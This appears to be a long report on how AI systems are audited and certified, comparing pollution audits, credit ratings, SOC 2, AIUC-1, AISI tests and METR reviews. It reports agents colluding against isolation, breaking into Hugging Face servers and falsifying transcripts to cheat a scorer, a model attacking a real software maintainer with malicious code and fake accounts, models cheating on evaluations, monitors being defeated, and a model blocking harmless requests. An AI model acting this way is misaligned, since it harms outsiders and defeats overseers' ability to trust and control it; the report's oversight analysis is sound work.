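Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors had not been told this might happen. At these plants, 56% of the colleges' readings were within the legal limit. The auditors reported a share about 29 percentage points higher, and many of their readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to raise suspicion than very low readings. Under the new system, the gap shrank to about 5 points.

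Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new rules. So the improvement did not come merely from attracting more honest firms. The researchers also mention a pessimistic view from psychology that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, and this result counts against it.

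The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. (The four researchers belong to J-PAL, a research network.) The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They faced the greatest risk from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

### Which change did the work?

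The experiment cannot show the effect of each change separately, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues explain that they had too few plants to test the changes one by one, and that some would probably not have worked alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, they would keep hiring those known to be lenient, even with occasional repeat readings. Without repeat readings, auditors might simply have kept the higher fee as profit. Random assignment would have done little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking samples.

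The accuracy bonus is a partial exception, because it started a year after the rest of the package. The pollution readings auditors reported then jumped under the new system but not under the old one, which suggests that the bonus helped. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the whole package, because the researchers did not assign the bonus at random and something else may have changed at the same time.

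The size of the fee alone does not seem to explain much, because the higher fee made honest work affordable but not especially profitable. Auditors received about 21,000 rupees more than the old average price, but the researchers estimate that doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees to their costs.

An AI developer that copied only one of the four changes therefore couldn't expect the same result. It might, for example, pay its auditor through a charity but still choose the auditor, decide the scope and face no repeat test. There are also two reasons to think that even all four changes together would be harder to use in AI. A second technician with the same instrument can measure the same chimney, but two teams may disagree about what counts as deception by a model. The regulator in Gujarat could also order a plant's electricity cut off, so the plants had to take a bad report seriously.

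### Melons and credit ratings

A paid audit can fail badly even if nobody falsifies anything. Jensen Farms, a melon grower in Colorado, paid for a food-safety audit of its packing plant in July 2011. The auditor, who worked for a subcontractor of the certifier PrimusLabs, scored the plant 96% and rated it "superior". Within days, people began to fall ill from *Listeria* bacteria on the farm's cantaloupes. The federal government counted 33 deaths from the outbreak, and FDA inspectors later found the bacteria on the packing equipment.

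The auditor wrote on the first page of the report that the farm put no disinfectant in its wash water, but the scoring system barely penalised this. Payment by the farm may have encouraged a lenient standard or a quick visit, but a different payer would not have helped much if the auditor had used the same scoresheet. One case can't show how often such audits fail, because an audit followed by no outbreak does not make the news.

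Credit ratings offer better evidence about payment. Companies pay rating agencies to grade the bonds they issue, and before the 2008 financial crisis the agencies gave top grades to many mortgage-based securities that later collapsed. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of this conflict of interest. Griffin and Tang found that, at one agency, the team monitoring existing ratings judged complex debt securities more accurately than the more business-minded team that issued the ratings. Strobl and Xia compared an issuer-paid agency's ratings with an investor-paid agency's ratings of the same companies, and found that they differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

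In 2008, New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree that issuers would pay for ratings upfront. An agency then gets paid even if the issuer dislikes the rating, which weakens one form of pressure, but the issuer still decides which agency to approach next time. Financial auditors have had their own overseer since 2002, under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but complaints about them have continued. Bloomberg Government's *High-Profile Frauds Renew Spotlight on Audit Firm Failures* (2025) describes allegations that an audit firm's top partners campaigned to keep a bank as a client. The bank failed weeks after receiving a clean audit.

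### The accusations against Delve

Some software companies, including AI companies, have recently faced questions about the security reports they show to customers. For the usual US report, called SOC 2, an accounting firm examines the company's security controls, such as limits on who can log in to its systems, and gives an opinion on them. A "Type II" report covers whether the controls worked over a set period. SOC 2 reports are legally voluntary, but many business customers require them.

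Delve is a start-up that sells software for preparing these reports. In March 2026, an anonymous employee of one of its clients accused it of producing fake ones. DeepDelver (2026) alleges in *Delve* that the company wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions itself, relied on audit firms that signed without checking, and gave clients ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place.

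The accusations draw on a leaked spreadsheet of clients' reports. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports contained nearly identical boilerplate, with the same grammatical errors. The auditor's conclusions were word-for-word the same in all 259 Type II reports, including a sentence with a missing word. The whistleblower also alleged that some conclusions were written before the observation period ended.

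Delve denies the claims. It says it does not issue reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the allegedly fake evidence consisted of standard templates. IANS, a cybersecurity research company, covered the dispute on 31 March 2026 and reported no finding by a court, a regulator or a professional body.

The identical wording is weaker evidence than it looks, because auditors use templates and opinions with no reported problems read much the same for every client. A missing word shared across reports shows that nobody proofread the template, but an auditor could still have done the tests. The allegation about timing is more serious, if true, because an auditor cannot know in March whether a control worked until June.

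It is also harder to tell who chose the auditor in Delve's case, because Delve acted as an intermediary between its clients and the audit firms. DeepDelver estimates that more than 99% of Delve's clients over six months used one of two audit firms. Delve says that customers can choose their own auditors and that the firms in its network are widely used.

The whistleblower, whose company was a Delve client, writes that Delve first quoted $15,000 and came down to $6,000 with a second certification and a security test included. The company then adopted Delve's standard policies, although it knew they described protections it did not have, because it lacked the time to rewrite them and wanted the report quickly so it could get on with other work. A client like that has no reason to pay extra for a stricter auditor, and the client's customers, who would benefit from one, are not party to the contract.

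### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

Outside testers of the most capable AI models often work without a fee, but developers can influence them in other ways. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, hundreds of the agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, to investigate.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the report from the inquiry, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack, looking for ways to cheat the program that scored their test.

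METR took no payment, as is its usual policy, but it accepted free credits for OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. The investigators had roughly 1,300 very long transcripts to analyse, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the model they used came from the same family as some of the agents in the attack.

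The credits probably compromised METR less than a $400,000 fee would have. METR could use them to run OpenAI's own models but not to pay salaries, and if it had bought them itself, the money would have gone to OpenAI. The bill would also have been large for an organisation that Brundage and colleagues estimate had between 21 and 50 staff. But a developer can stop supplying credits or transcripts, and METR could not have bought the transcripts anywhere.

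OpenAI had more direct influence over the scope. It set the dates the inquiry would cover, 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation, and its plans to prevent a repeat. The inquiry could therefore establish in detail what the agents did, but it was not designed to judge whether OpenAI had responded well.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' written reasoning to 30, while the private version had more than 100. As a safeguard, the investigators had agreed at the outset that they could describe the scope and terms of the work, and they state on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Evolv's customers had no such statement from which to learn that a longer report existed.

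| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, experiment | METR at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | The plant | Chance | OpenAI |
| Who paid? | The plant | A central fund | No fee; OpenAI gave credits |
| Did pay depend on the result? | Indirectly, through repeat business | On accuracy, in the second year | No fee, but future access might |
| Who set the scope? | The audit rules | The audit rules | OpenAI set the dates |
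| Who supplied access? | The plant | The plant | OpenAI |
| Who could edit the report? | The auditor, possibly to please the plant | The auditor | OpenAI could redact |
| Who checked the auditor? | The regulator, rarely | Engineering colleges | No standing body |

A critic on the forum LessWrong argued that the result "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could redact it and, if it disliked the findings, could withdraw the credits or leave METR out of the next investigation. Wijk and colleagues partly concede the second point. They write that they knew they risked discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but they stand by their conclusions.

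"In any sense" goes too far. The report describes agents working out how to falsify their own transcripts, which a company would be unlikely to publicize by choice. OpenAI also gave the investigators more access when they asked for it. The investigators had planned to spend two days at the company but stayed six, because OpenAI invited them back after they raised questions about the data and pointed out that it was incomplete. But the critic is right that all this depended on OpenAI's goodwill. Brundage and colleagues had described the same problem in January 2026, before the incident. Developers take part voluntarily, so assessors may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lose them access to the next model.

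### The dismissals at OpenAI

An AI auditor also depends on the developer's employees, who know which records exist and what they mean. About five weeks after METR published its report, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the inquiry, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the incident.

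*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI publicly said the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident, and that by 9 October it had not disclosed its specific reasons.

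Korbak's account differs on this point. He said OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. The other two cases have less to do with METR. Wang said OpenAI's reason was her access to an executive's email, which the company had given her for recruiting and had failed to remove when she asked. Balesni had been working with outsiders on a different project, an agreement between AI companies to keep their models' reasoning open to monitoring. He believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

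In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the company was still developing its internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak made every effort to follow them as they stood at the time. They deny leaking to the press. They also worry that OpenAI could use the dismissals to justify cutting back its work with METR, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees.

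Both accounts of Korbak's dismissal could be partly true. He might have told METR something that OpenAI's rules did not allow, which the company could call careless handling of information and he could call doing his job. Outsiders can't judge this without knowing what he shared and what the rules were at the time.

Whatever the reason, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an auditor. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Written rules would also protect the company, since an employee who broke them could not easily claim to have misunderstood. An auditor would benefit from having such rules in the contract before work begins, along with a guarantee that the developer will not punish staff for answering questions within them.

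### Other ways to pay

One remedy is to stop letting developers choose and pay their auditors, but somebody still has to pay, and few people can do the work. Brundage and colleagues discuss funding audits through insurers, business customers, a regulator-run fund or an industry levy. They recommend none of these yet, because there is little evidence about which works best, but they want progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

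The objection about money is easier to answer than the one about staff. A levy of 0.1% on $100 billion of AI sales would raise $100 million a year, which is more than the £66 million annual funding of the UK AI Security Institute, which has over 100 technical staff. But Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people assess the safety of the most capable AI systems full-time, and a new fund could not quickly train many more. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would shrink the pool further, because many of these experts own shares in the companies they would audit. The proposed compromise is to bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs.

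Random assignment is harder when qualified auditors are scarce. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could all measure the same pollutants. AI evaluators specialise, with Apollo Research concentrating on deception and SecureBio on biological risks, so a random draw could send the wrong experts. Drawing from only the two or three groups qualified for each subject would still stop a developer from picking the most lenient one. But the developer would have to show its secrets to a team it had not chosen, which might also be working for its competitors. It could reasonably ask to exclude an auditor with a real conflict of interest, although each exclusion would give it back some control over who audits it.

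Repeat audits need fewer experts. A second team could reanalyse a random fifth of the transcripts in an inquiry like METR's, about 260 of the 1,300, and compare its conclusions with the first team's. In Gujarat, the colleges that took the repeat readings were not allowed to audit those plants, so they had no business to gain by embarrassing or protecting the auditor. A government institute might do the repeat audits in AI. Someone could also check the auditors in advance. Stan reports that California's legislature has passed SB 813, under which the state would certify AI verifiers by January 2028.

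Disclosure takes almost no effort. Standard contract terms could require auditors to publish, much as METR did, who paid, what the developer excluded and whether it removed anything. But a reader who learns that a developer supplied the credits and set the scope still doesn't know how much to discount the findings. Disclosure works best when readers can act on it, for example by refusing to accept a report that the developer could have suppressed.

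Buyers have better reasons than sellers to want a strict audit, but they may wait for someone else to fund it. Suppose an audit costs $500,000 and is worth $20,000 to each of 100 companies considering the same AI agent. The audit is worth $2 million to the group, but no single company would pay for it. The companies could share the cost through subscriptions, which partly fund ConsumerLab's supplement tests, but companies that don't subscribe may learn the results anyway.

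An insurer that pays claims when an AI agent causes a loss wants to know how risky the agent is, and it can spread the cost of audits over many policies. Brundage and colleagues think this makes insurers natural clients for auditors. But insurers are interested only in the losses they have agreed to cover, which may not include harm to strangers or a disaster too large to insure. A company that both certifies and insures, as AIUC does, also has mixed incentives, because it earns money from each certificate it issues and loses money on bad ones.

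Gujarat eventually adopted a system in which the plants still pay for their audits. According to J-PAL, software has assigned auditors to plants at random since 2015, and the plants pay a fixed price. A similar system would let AI developers pay for scarce expertise without choosing the auditor or negotiating the fee. But Gujarat's plants have to submit an audit, while an AI developer in a voluntary scheme can leave if it dislikes the auditor it is assigned. The scheme would therefore need customers, insurers or the law to penalize developers that leave.

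## The AI certificates and outside evaluations now on offer

Suppose five sellers want to supply the company's refund agent, and each sends evidence from an outside body. The first sends a certificate for how it manages its AI work, the second an accountant's report on its computer security, and the third a certificate for the agent itself. The fourth cites a government institute's tests of the model behind its agent, and the fifth cites a public ranking. All five can truthfully advertise outside scrutiny, but the first two documents include no assessment of how any AI system behaves.

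### ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2

ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for how an organisation manages AI. An organisation that follows it sets a policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, and corrects the problems it finds. A certifier checks that it does. The American accreditation body ANAB first approved a certifier for this standard only in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an audit firm that received its own approval the following May.

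An auditor visiting the refund agent's seller might find that staff had listed fraud as a risk, that a manager was in charge of preventing it, and that engineers had fixed the cause of the last incident. A seller with these habits is probably a safer choice than one without them. But ISO 42001 sets no limit on how often fraud may succeed, so the seller could keep its certificate even if one attempt in ten worked. Sensiba writes that the standard "does not measure whether a particular agent's safeguards actually work". That description is accurate, though Sensiba also sells audits under a newer standard for agents and gains when sellers decide they need both.

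SOC 2, the type of report that Delve's accusers say it faked, covers a company's security controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants governs it. For the refund agent, a SOC 2 report could show whether the seller promptly cuts off former employees' access to customer records. But even if the server were perfectly secure, the agent could still send money to the wrong person.

Unlike a logo, a SOC 2 Type II report can show a buyer specific weaknesses, because it describes the auditor's tests and lists the controls that failed them. Buyers have to ask for the report, and sellers usually share it only with customers who agree to keep it confidential.

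### AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 as a standard for the agents themselves. It covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. Cabahu's *axigetik*, a consultancy's sales listing, describes 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory controls and 65 optional ones, so two certified agents may have rather different protections.

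The seller and an audit firm first agree on which agent the certificate will cover. The auditor then reviews the seller's policies and, according to Sensiba, the code, settings and logs of the version that customers use. AIUC tests the agent with thousands of adversarial prompts, messages written to make it fail. To test the refund agent, for example, AIUC might pose as a manager and order an immediate payment. Schellman (2026), the first audit firm that AIUC approved, says the attacks come from real incidents.

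AIUC repeats its technical tests at least every three months and updates its standard every quarter, and the auditor returns once a year. This schedule is more demanding than that of USP and NSF, which generally test a supplement's contents once a year, but an AI agent can also change much faster than a supplement's formula. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, as the security specialist Lenny Zeltser points out (Zeltser, *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*). He advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly test.

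Buyers should also ask how many of the attacks succeeded. If a tester tried 3,000 and 1% worked, a fraudster would still have 30 to choose from, with effects that might range from a rude reply to an emptied account. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy a requirement in the parts of the standard that depend on judgement, such as safety and effects on society, so buyers should check whether anyone tested the agent's behaviour in those areas.

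The seller also has considerable freedom over what is certified. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the seller decides which of its products count as agents and which tools and data the audit covers. It could get a refund agent certified that only looks up orders, then sell a version that can also send money. "AIUC-1 certified" would then be as incomplete as "made with lab-tested magnesium". A careful buyer would compare the tools, model version and data connections in the audit report with those in the contract.

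Sellers can also choose among a growing number of auditors. Schellman received its approval in February 2026, and Sensiba later listed Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind. BSI also offers the audit of policies and controls, through its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that helped develop the standard, recommends certification to companies whose customers are pressing them for evidence, among others. Those customers have some influence over the requirements. According to Sensiba, more than 250 security leaders from large companies now back the standard, up from about 60 reported by Schellman in February.

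### One company in several roles

AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates, approves the auditors and sells insurance for agents. Under ISO 42001, a standards organisation writes the standard, independent certifiers issue the certificates, and accreditation bodies approve the certifiers. Certifiers sometimes help write their own standards, as NSF did for supplements. But USADA expects a supplement certifier to hold accreditation from a higher body, and Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 rests on AIUC's own authority. arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry on a site about software quality, also cautions that a single small company runs the scheme commercially.

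Zeltser reports Zack Korman's argument that combining these roles creates conflicts of interest at every step. AIUC earns money when an agent passes and may earn more when the seller buys a policy, so a strict test could cost it both payments. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 crisis.

AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict because their insurance business would bear losses on agents they had certified. Rune Kvist, the chief executive, told Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk", with better terms for safer agents. This is a serious answer, because rating agencies, by contrast, did not have to compensate investors each time a highly rated bond collapsed. In Dulleck and colleagues' laboratory market, liability also improved sellers' conduct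 much more than letting buyers verify the service did. In that experiment the seller was liable, though, whereas here the certifier would bear some of the liability.

The strength of the incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. If a weak agent had a 5% chance of causing a $2 million claim, the expected cost would be $100,000. AIUC would receive $40,000 for the certificate and $20,000 for the policy, so if it bore the whole loss, it would lose $40,000 on average by certifying and insuring the agent.

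If other insurers take three-quarters of both the premium and the claims, AIUC instead expects to gain $20,000, because it keeps the full certificate fee and $5,000 of the premium but pays only $25,000 in claims. If the seller buys a certificate and no policy, AIUC keeps its $40,000 and has no claims to pay. These figures are invented and ignore the cost of testing, but they show that a buyer would need to know whether the seller bought a policy and what share of claims AIUC pays before relying on the founders' argument. Goldman reports that AIUC was working with insurance partners in 2025 but was not yet naming them.

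AIUC also has ties to Anthropic, whose Claude models power many agents. Kvist was an early Anthropic employee, and one of Anthropic's founders invested in AIUC. Another AIUC founder, Rajiv Dattani, was chief operating officer of METR, the non-profit that investigated OpenAI's agents. He and several METR staff contributed to the proposal for frontier AI audits by Brundage and colleagues. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a field with a few hundred specialists, but they matter to a buyer comparing an agent built on Claude with one built on a competitor's model.

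### Tests by government institutes

Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute, which sells no certificates or insurance. Developers also give it access that ordinary customers cannot get. A 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, shows how much difference this access can make.

The institute gave the model a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the usual safeguards against hacking were off and the institute had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, or 21%, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it.

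The institute reported the failure on 4 August and published a further investigation in October. Anthropic released its own analysis alongside the October investigation, calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Supplement certifiers rarely publish anything comparable.

The 21% figure comes from a hacking task, run without the safeguards that come with Anthropic's general-release models, so it is not the chance that a buyer's refund agent will attack a stranger. The result is more useful to people who worry about what the model could do if those safeguards failed. It is also not a certificate, because the institute reported what happened in one set of tests without declaring the model fit or unfit for sale.

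AISI's tests have also raised doubts about capability scores. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models cheated in all of the institute's capability evaluations. According to CyberScoop, some searched the internet or probed the testing software for the solution, and fewer than half called the rule-breaking wrong when a user challenged them. A model can therefore score highly by finding the answer instead of solving the task. More capable models were no more likely to cheat, and the researchers blame training methods, so a buyer can't judge a model's honesty by its general ability.

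### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR does several kinds of work that require developers to give it access. METR's *Updates* lists evaluations of new models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It also describes two exercises, one at each company, in which testers spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems that monitor AI agents inside the company. Testers found new weaknesses in both.

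METR also reviews the reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. This is more like asking an outside chemist whether a supplement maker's safety file supports its conclusion than like testing the capsule. The chemist may decide that the capsule is probably safe but that the file is poor.

In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate (METR 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that had too few participants and badly framed questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but later evidence, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it. Anthropic then planned changes to the report,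 and METR published a review of the revised version but advised readers to use the original review.

Anthropic's next risk report came out in August and ran to 186 pages. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary from a cybersecurity perspective, notes that the company had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low".

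METR reviewed that part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October. The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

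How long a low risk rating stays valid depends partly on the reason for it. A capsule with an unidentified impurity that is harmless only because the dose is tiny may be harmful at ten times the size. Similarly, a low rating that depends on a model's limited capabilities is weak evidence that the next, more capable model is also low-risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not examine the company's systems. The internal version still changed their view, because it included examples that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker and that were missing from the public version. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but did neither, and METR changed no conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

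Terms like these have improved since METR's first tests of commercial models. METR regarded those tests as informal pilots and had no right to disclose the findings outside the companies. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessors have, along with company computers and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR team's risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report on the arrangement (Akinai, 2026).

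### The evidence Anthropic removed

A reviewer with deeper access can also learn more that it is not allowed to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's help with the research was probably the main reason.

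Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is plausible, since competitors would want a detailed account of how one company doubled its pace. METR could freely state its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

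Readers therefore know roughly what they are missing, but they can't check the reasoning. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. This ambiguity makes the secrecy matter more. A shopper can look up the lead limit a product had to meet even when USP withholds the laboratory report, but a reader of METR's assessment has to trust its judgement about ambiguous evidence.

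Better relations between developers and reviewers would not fully solve this. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could simply confirm or reject. She worries that people talk about "auditing" as if the science were more developed than it is.

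Not every outside evaluation is redacted this heavily. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, none of the four companies had removed anything important to the report's conclusions. The companies may have removed less because the material was less useful to competitors.

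METR was at least willing to contradict Anthropic in public. On the same day as the November assessment, it published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought that Anthropic had understated the acceleration and that those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

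### Can METR check a company like Anthropic?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that every leading developer give embedded evaluators such as METR ongoing access, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because bank supervisors work for the government and have legal powers, while Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Gyges adds that METR has about 35 employees while Anthropic has thousands, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies.

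Gyges also questions METR's funding. METR says that it relies on donations, has never accepted money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European Union's AI Office, and its donors include the UK AI Security Institute. It does accept large amounts of free model use, and has done so from OpenAI. Gyges argues that this free use is worth millions of dollars. Gyges also says that METR received $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND, which had received money from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.

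The funding chain from Anthropic's investors to METR is long, and Gyges concedes that there is no proof anyone intended the money to reach METR. METR said in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could probably survive without any single grant of that size. Social ties are harder to assess from outside. METR's published criticism of Anthropic's evidence is somewhat reassuring, although readers cannot know whether an evaluator without those ties would have been harsher.

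Gyges is more convincing about power, because METR can report that a risk report is inadequate but cannot order Anthropic to fix it or to delay a model. A company that uses METR's work as evidence of safety should not imply that METR approved the product.

### Testers who need no permission

ConsumerLab can buy a supplement in a shop and test it without asking the maker for a bottle. Researchers can test public AI models in much the same way. Suppose a security company gives the same tasks to agents built on several public models and publishes how often each one cheated. It might find that one of a developer's models cheated in 5% of runs and another in 40%. A certificate for the developer's procedures could not help a buyer choose between the two. The published results would also show which models did badly, which a list of certificate holders does not.

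The percentages would apply only to the tester's own tasks, and a refund agent may have quite different opportunities to misbehave. Buyers using such a ranking should check whether the tasks resemble their own work.

Publishing without the developer's permission removes one source of pressure but not every conflict of interest. A security company benefits when customers worry about misbehaving agents, as SuppCo benefits from worries about supplements. The security company might also want business from the developers it ranks. ConsumerLab has a similar conflict because it takes money from sellers as well as subscribers. METR's donors and the taxpayers who fund the UK institute have less to gain from a particular result, but METR and the institute need developers' cooperation for their most revealing work.

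Independent testers also see less, because they cannot switch off a public model's safeguards, examine an unreleased model or watch how a developer uses AI internally. According to Brundage and colleagues, outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. An AI developer can also close a tester's account, whereas a supplement maker can't easily stop someone from buying its capsules in a shop. Brundage and colleagues want "safe harbors" to protect researchers who test in good faith.

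### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Object judged | Depth of access | Who pays | Are failures published? | Closest supplement equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The organisation's AI procedures | Policies, records and staff | Seller | No | A factory audit without a test of the capsules |
| SOC 2 report | The organisation's security controls | Controls and records | Seller | Not publicly; customers can read about failed controls | A check of the warehouse locks |
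| AIUC-1 certificate | One agent and the controls around it | Code, settings, logs and adversarial tests | Seller | Not routinely; buyers have to ask for test results | NSF's audits and tests, if NSF also insured the maker |
| UK AI Security Institute test | A model's abilities and conduct | Can include unreleased models and disabled safeguards | Taxpayers | Yes, as with Mythos 5 | An FDA laboratory test at the maker's invitation |
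| METR's October 2026 review | Anthropic's case that misalignment risk was low | The internal risk report only | METR's donors | Yes, though Anthropic could have vetoed it | A chemist's review of the maker's safety file |
| METR's November 2026 assessment | The effect of AI on Anthropic's research | Extensive non-public data | METR's donors | Conclusions yes; most of the key evidence no | A chemist inside the factory who must keep the recipe secret |
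| Outside ranking of public models | Whatever the tester chooses to measure | Public products | The tester or its funders | If the tester chooses to | ConsumerLab's tests of bottles from shops |

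## Why an AI test may not describe the model in use

When a laboratory measures 198 milligrams of magnesium in a capsule, the result usually still holds after the bottle reaches the shop, for four reasons. The contents change slowly, chemists agree on how to measure them, they know roughly how large the error may be, and magnesium is the same whether or not anyone is measuring it. Supplement tests sometimes fall short of this, since melatonin breaks down in storage and pectin can spoil a creatine measurement, but tests of AI models have trouble in all four respects.

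### The tested model and the delivered one

In April 2025, Meta advertised its new Llama 4 Maverick model with a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by visitors' votes between them. Meta attributed the score to an "experimental chat version" in its announcement, but it also called Maverick the best model in its class, and readers could easily take the score as evidence about the model they could download. LMArena, which runs the ranking, then said that Meta had entered "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and should have made this clearer. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes both the announcement and LMArena's statement.

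LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The experimental model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, according to The Decoder (2025). The version Meta had released to the public ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. The Decoder cautions that the gaps between models' scores are often marginal, so the drop in rank may exaggerate the drop in quality. The score of 1417 was probably a fair measure of how much voters liked the experimental model, but few people could use that model.

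Even when customers get the model that was tested, they use it as part of a larger product. The seller of a refund agent adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each customer's message. The seller also connects tools, such as one for sending money, and chooses safeguards, such as a filter for suspicious requests. With four prompts, three sets of tools and two filters, the seller could build 24 different agents on one model. An agent instructed to ask a manager about every refund over $50 may pass a fraud test that the same model would fail without that instruction.

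Developers also sell different versions of the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model with different safeguards. Fable is generally available and blocks more requests in biology and cybersecurity, including some harmless ones, while Mythos is limited to approved users. Anthropic ran its standard safety evaluations on Mythos. The results are informative about the underlying model, but a security firm using Fable may find its work blocked. A safeguard can also change which model replies. In its corrections to the card for the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic mentions a safeguard, concerning the development of advanced language models, that switches to an Opus model.

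The product can also change after the test. A developer can replace the model behind an unchanged name, or a seller can edit the prompt, without the customer noticing. A test done before release may also cover a different version from the one released. METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the day the model came out, but its observations dated from 23 September and concerned a snapshot that METR elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". METR disclosed this, so readers can tell that the model may have changed in the seven weeks between.

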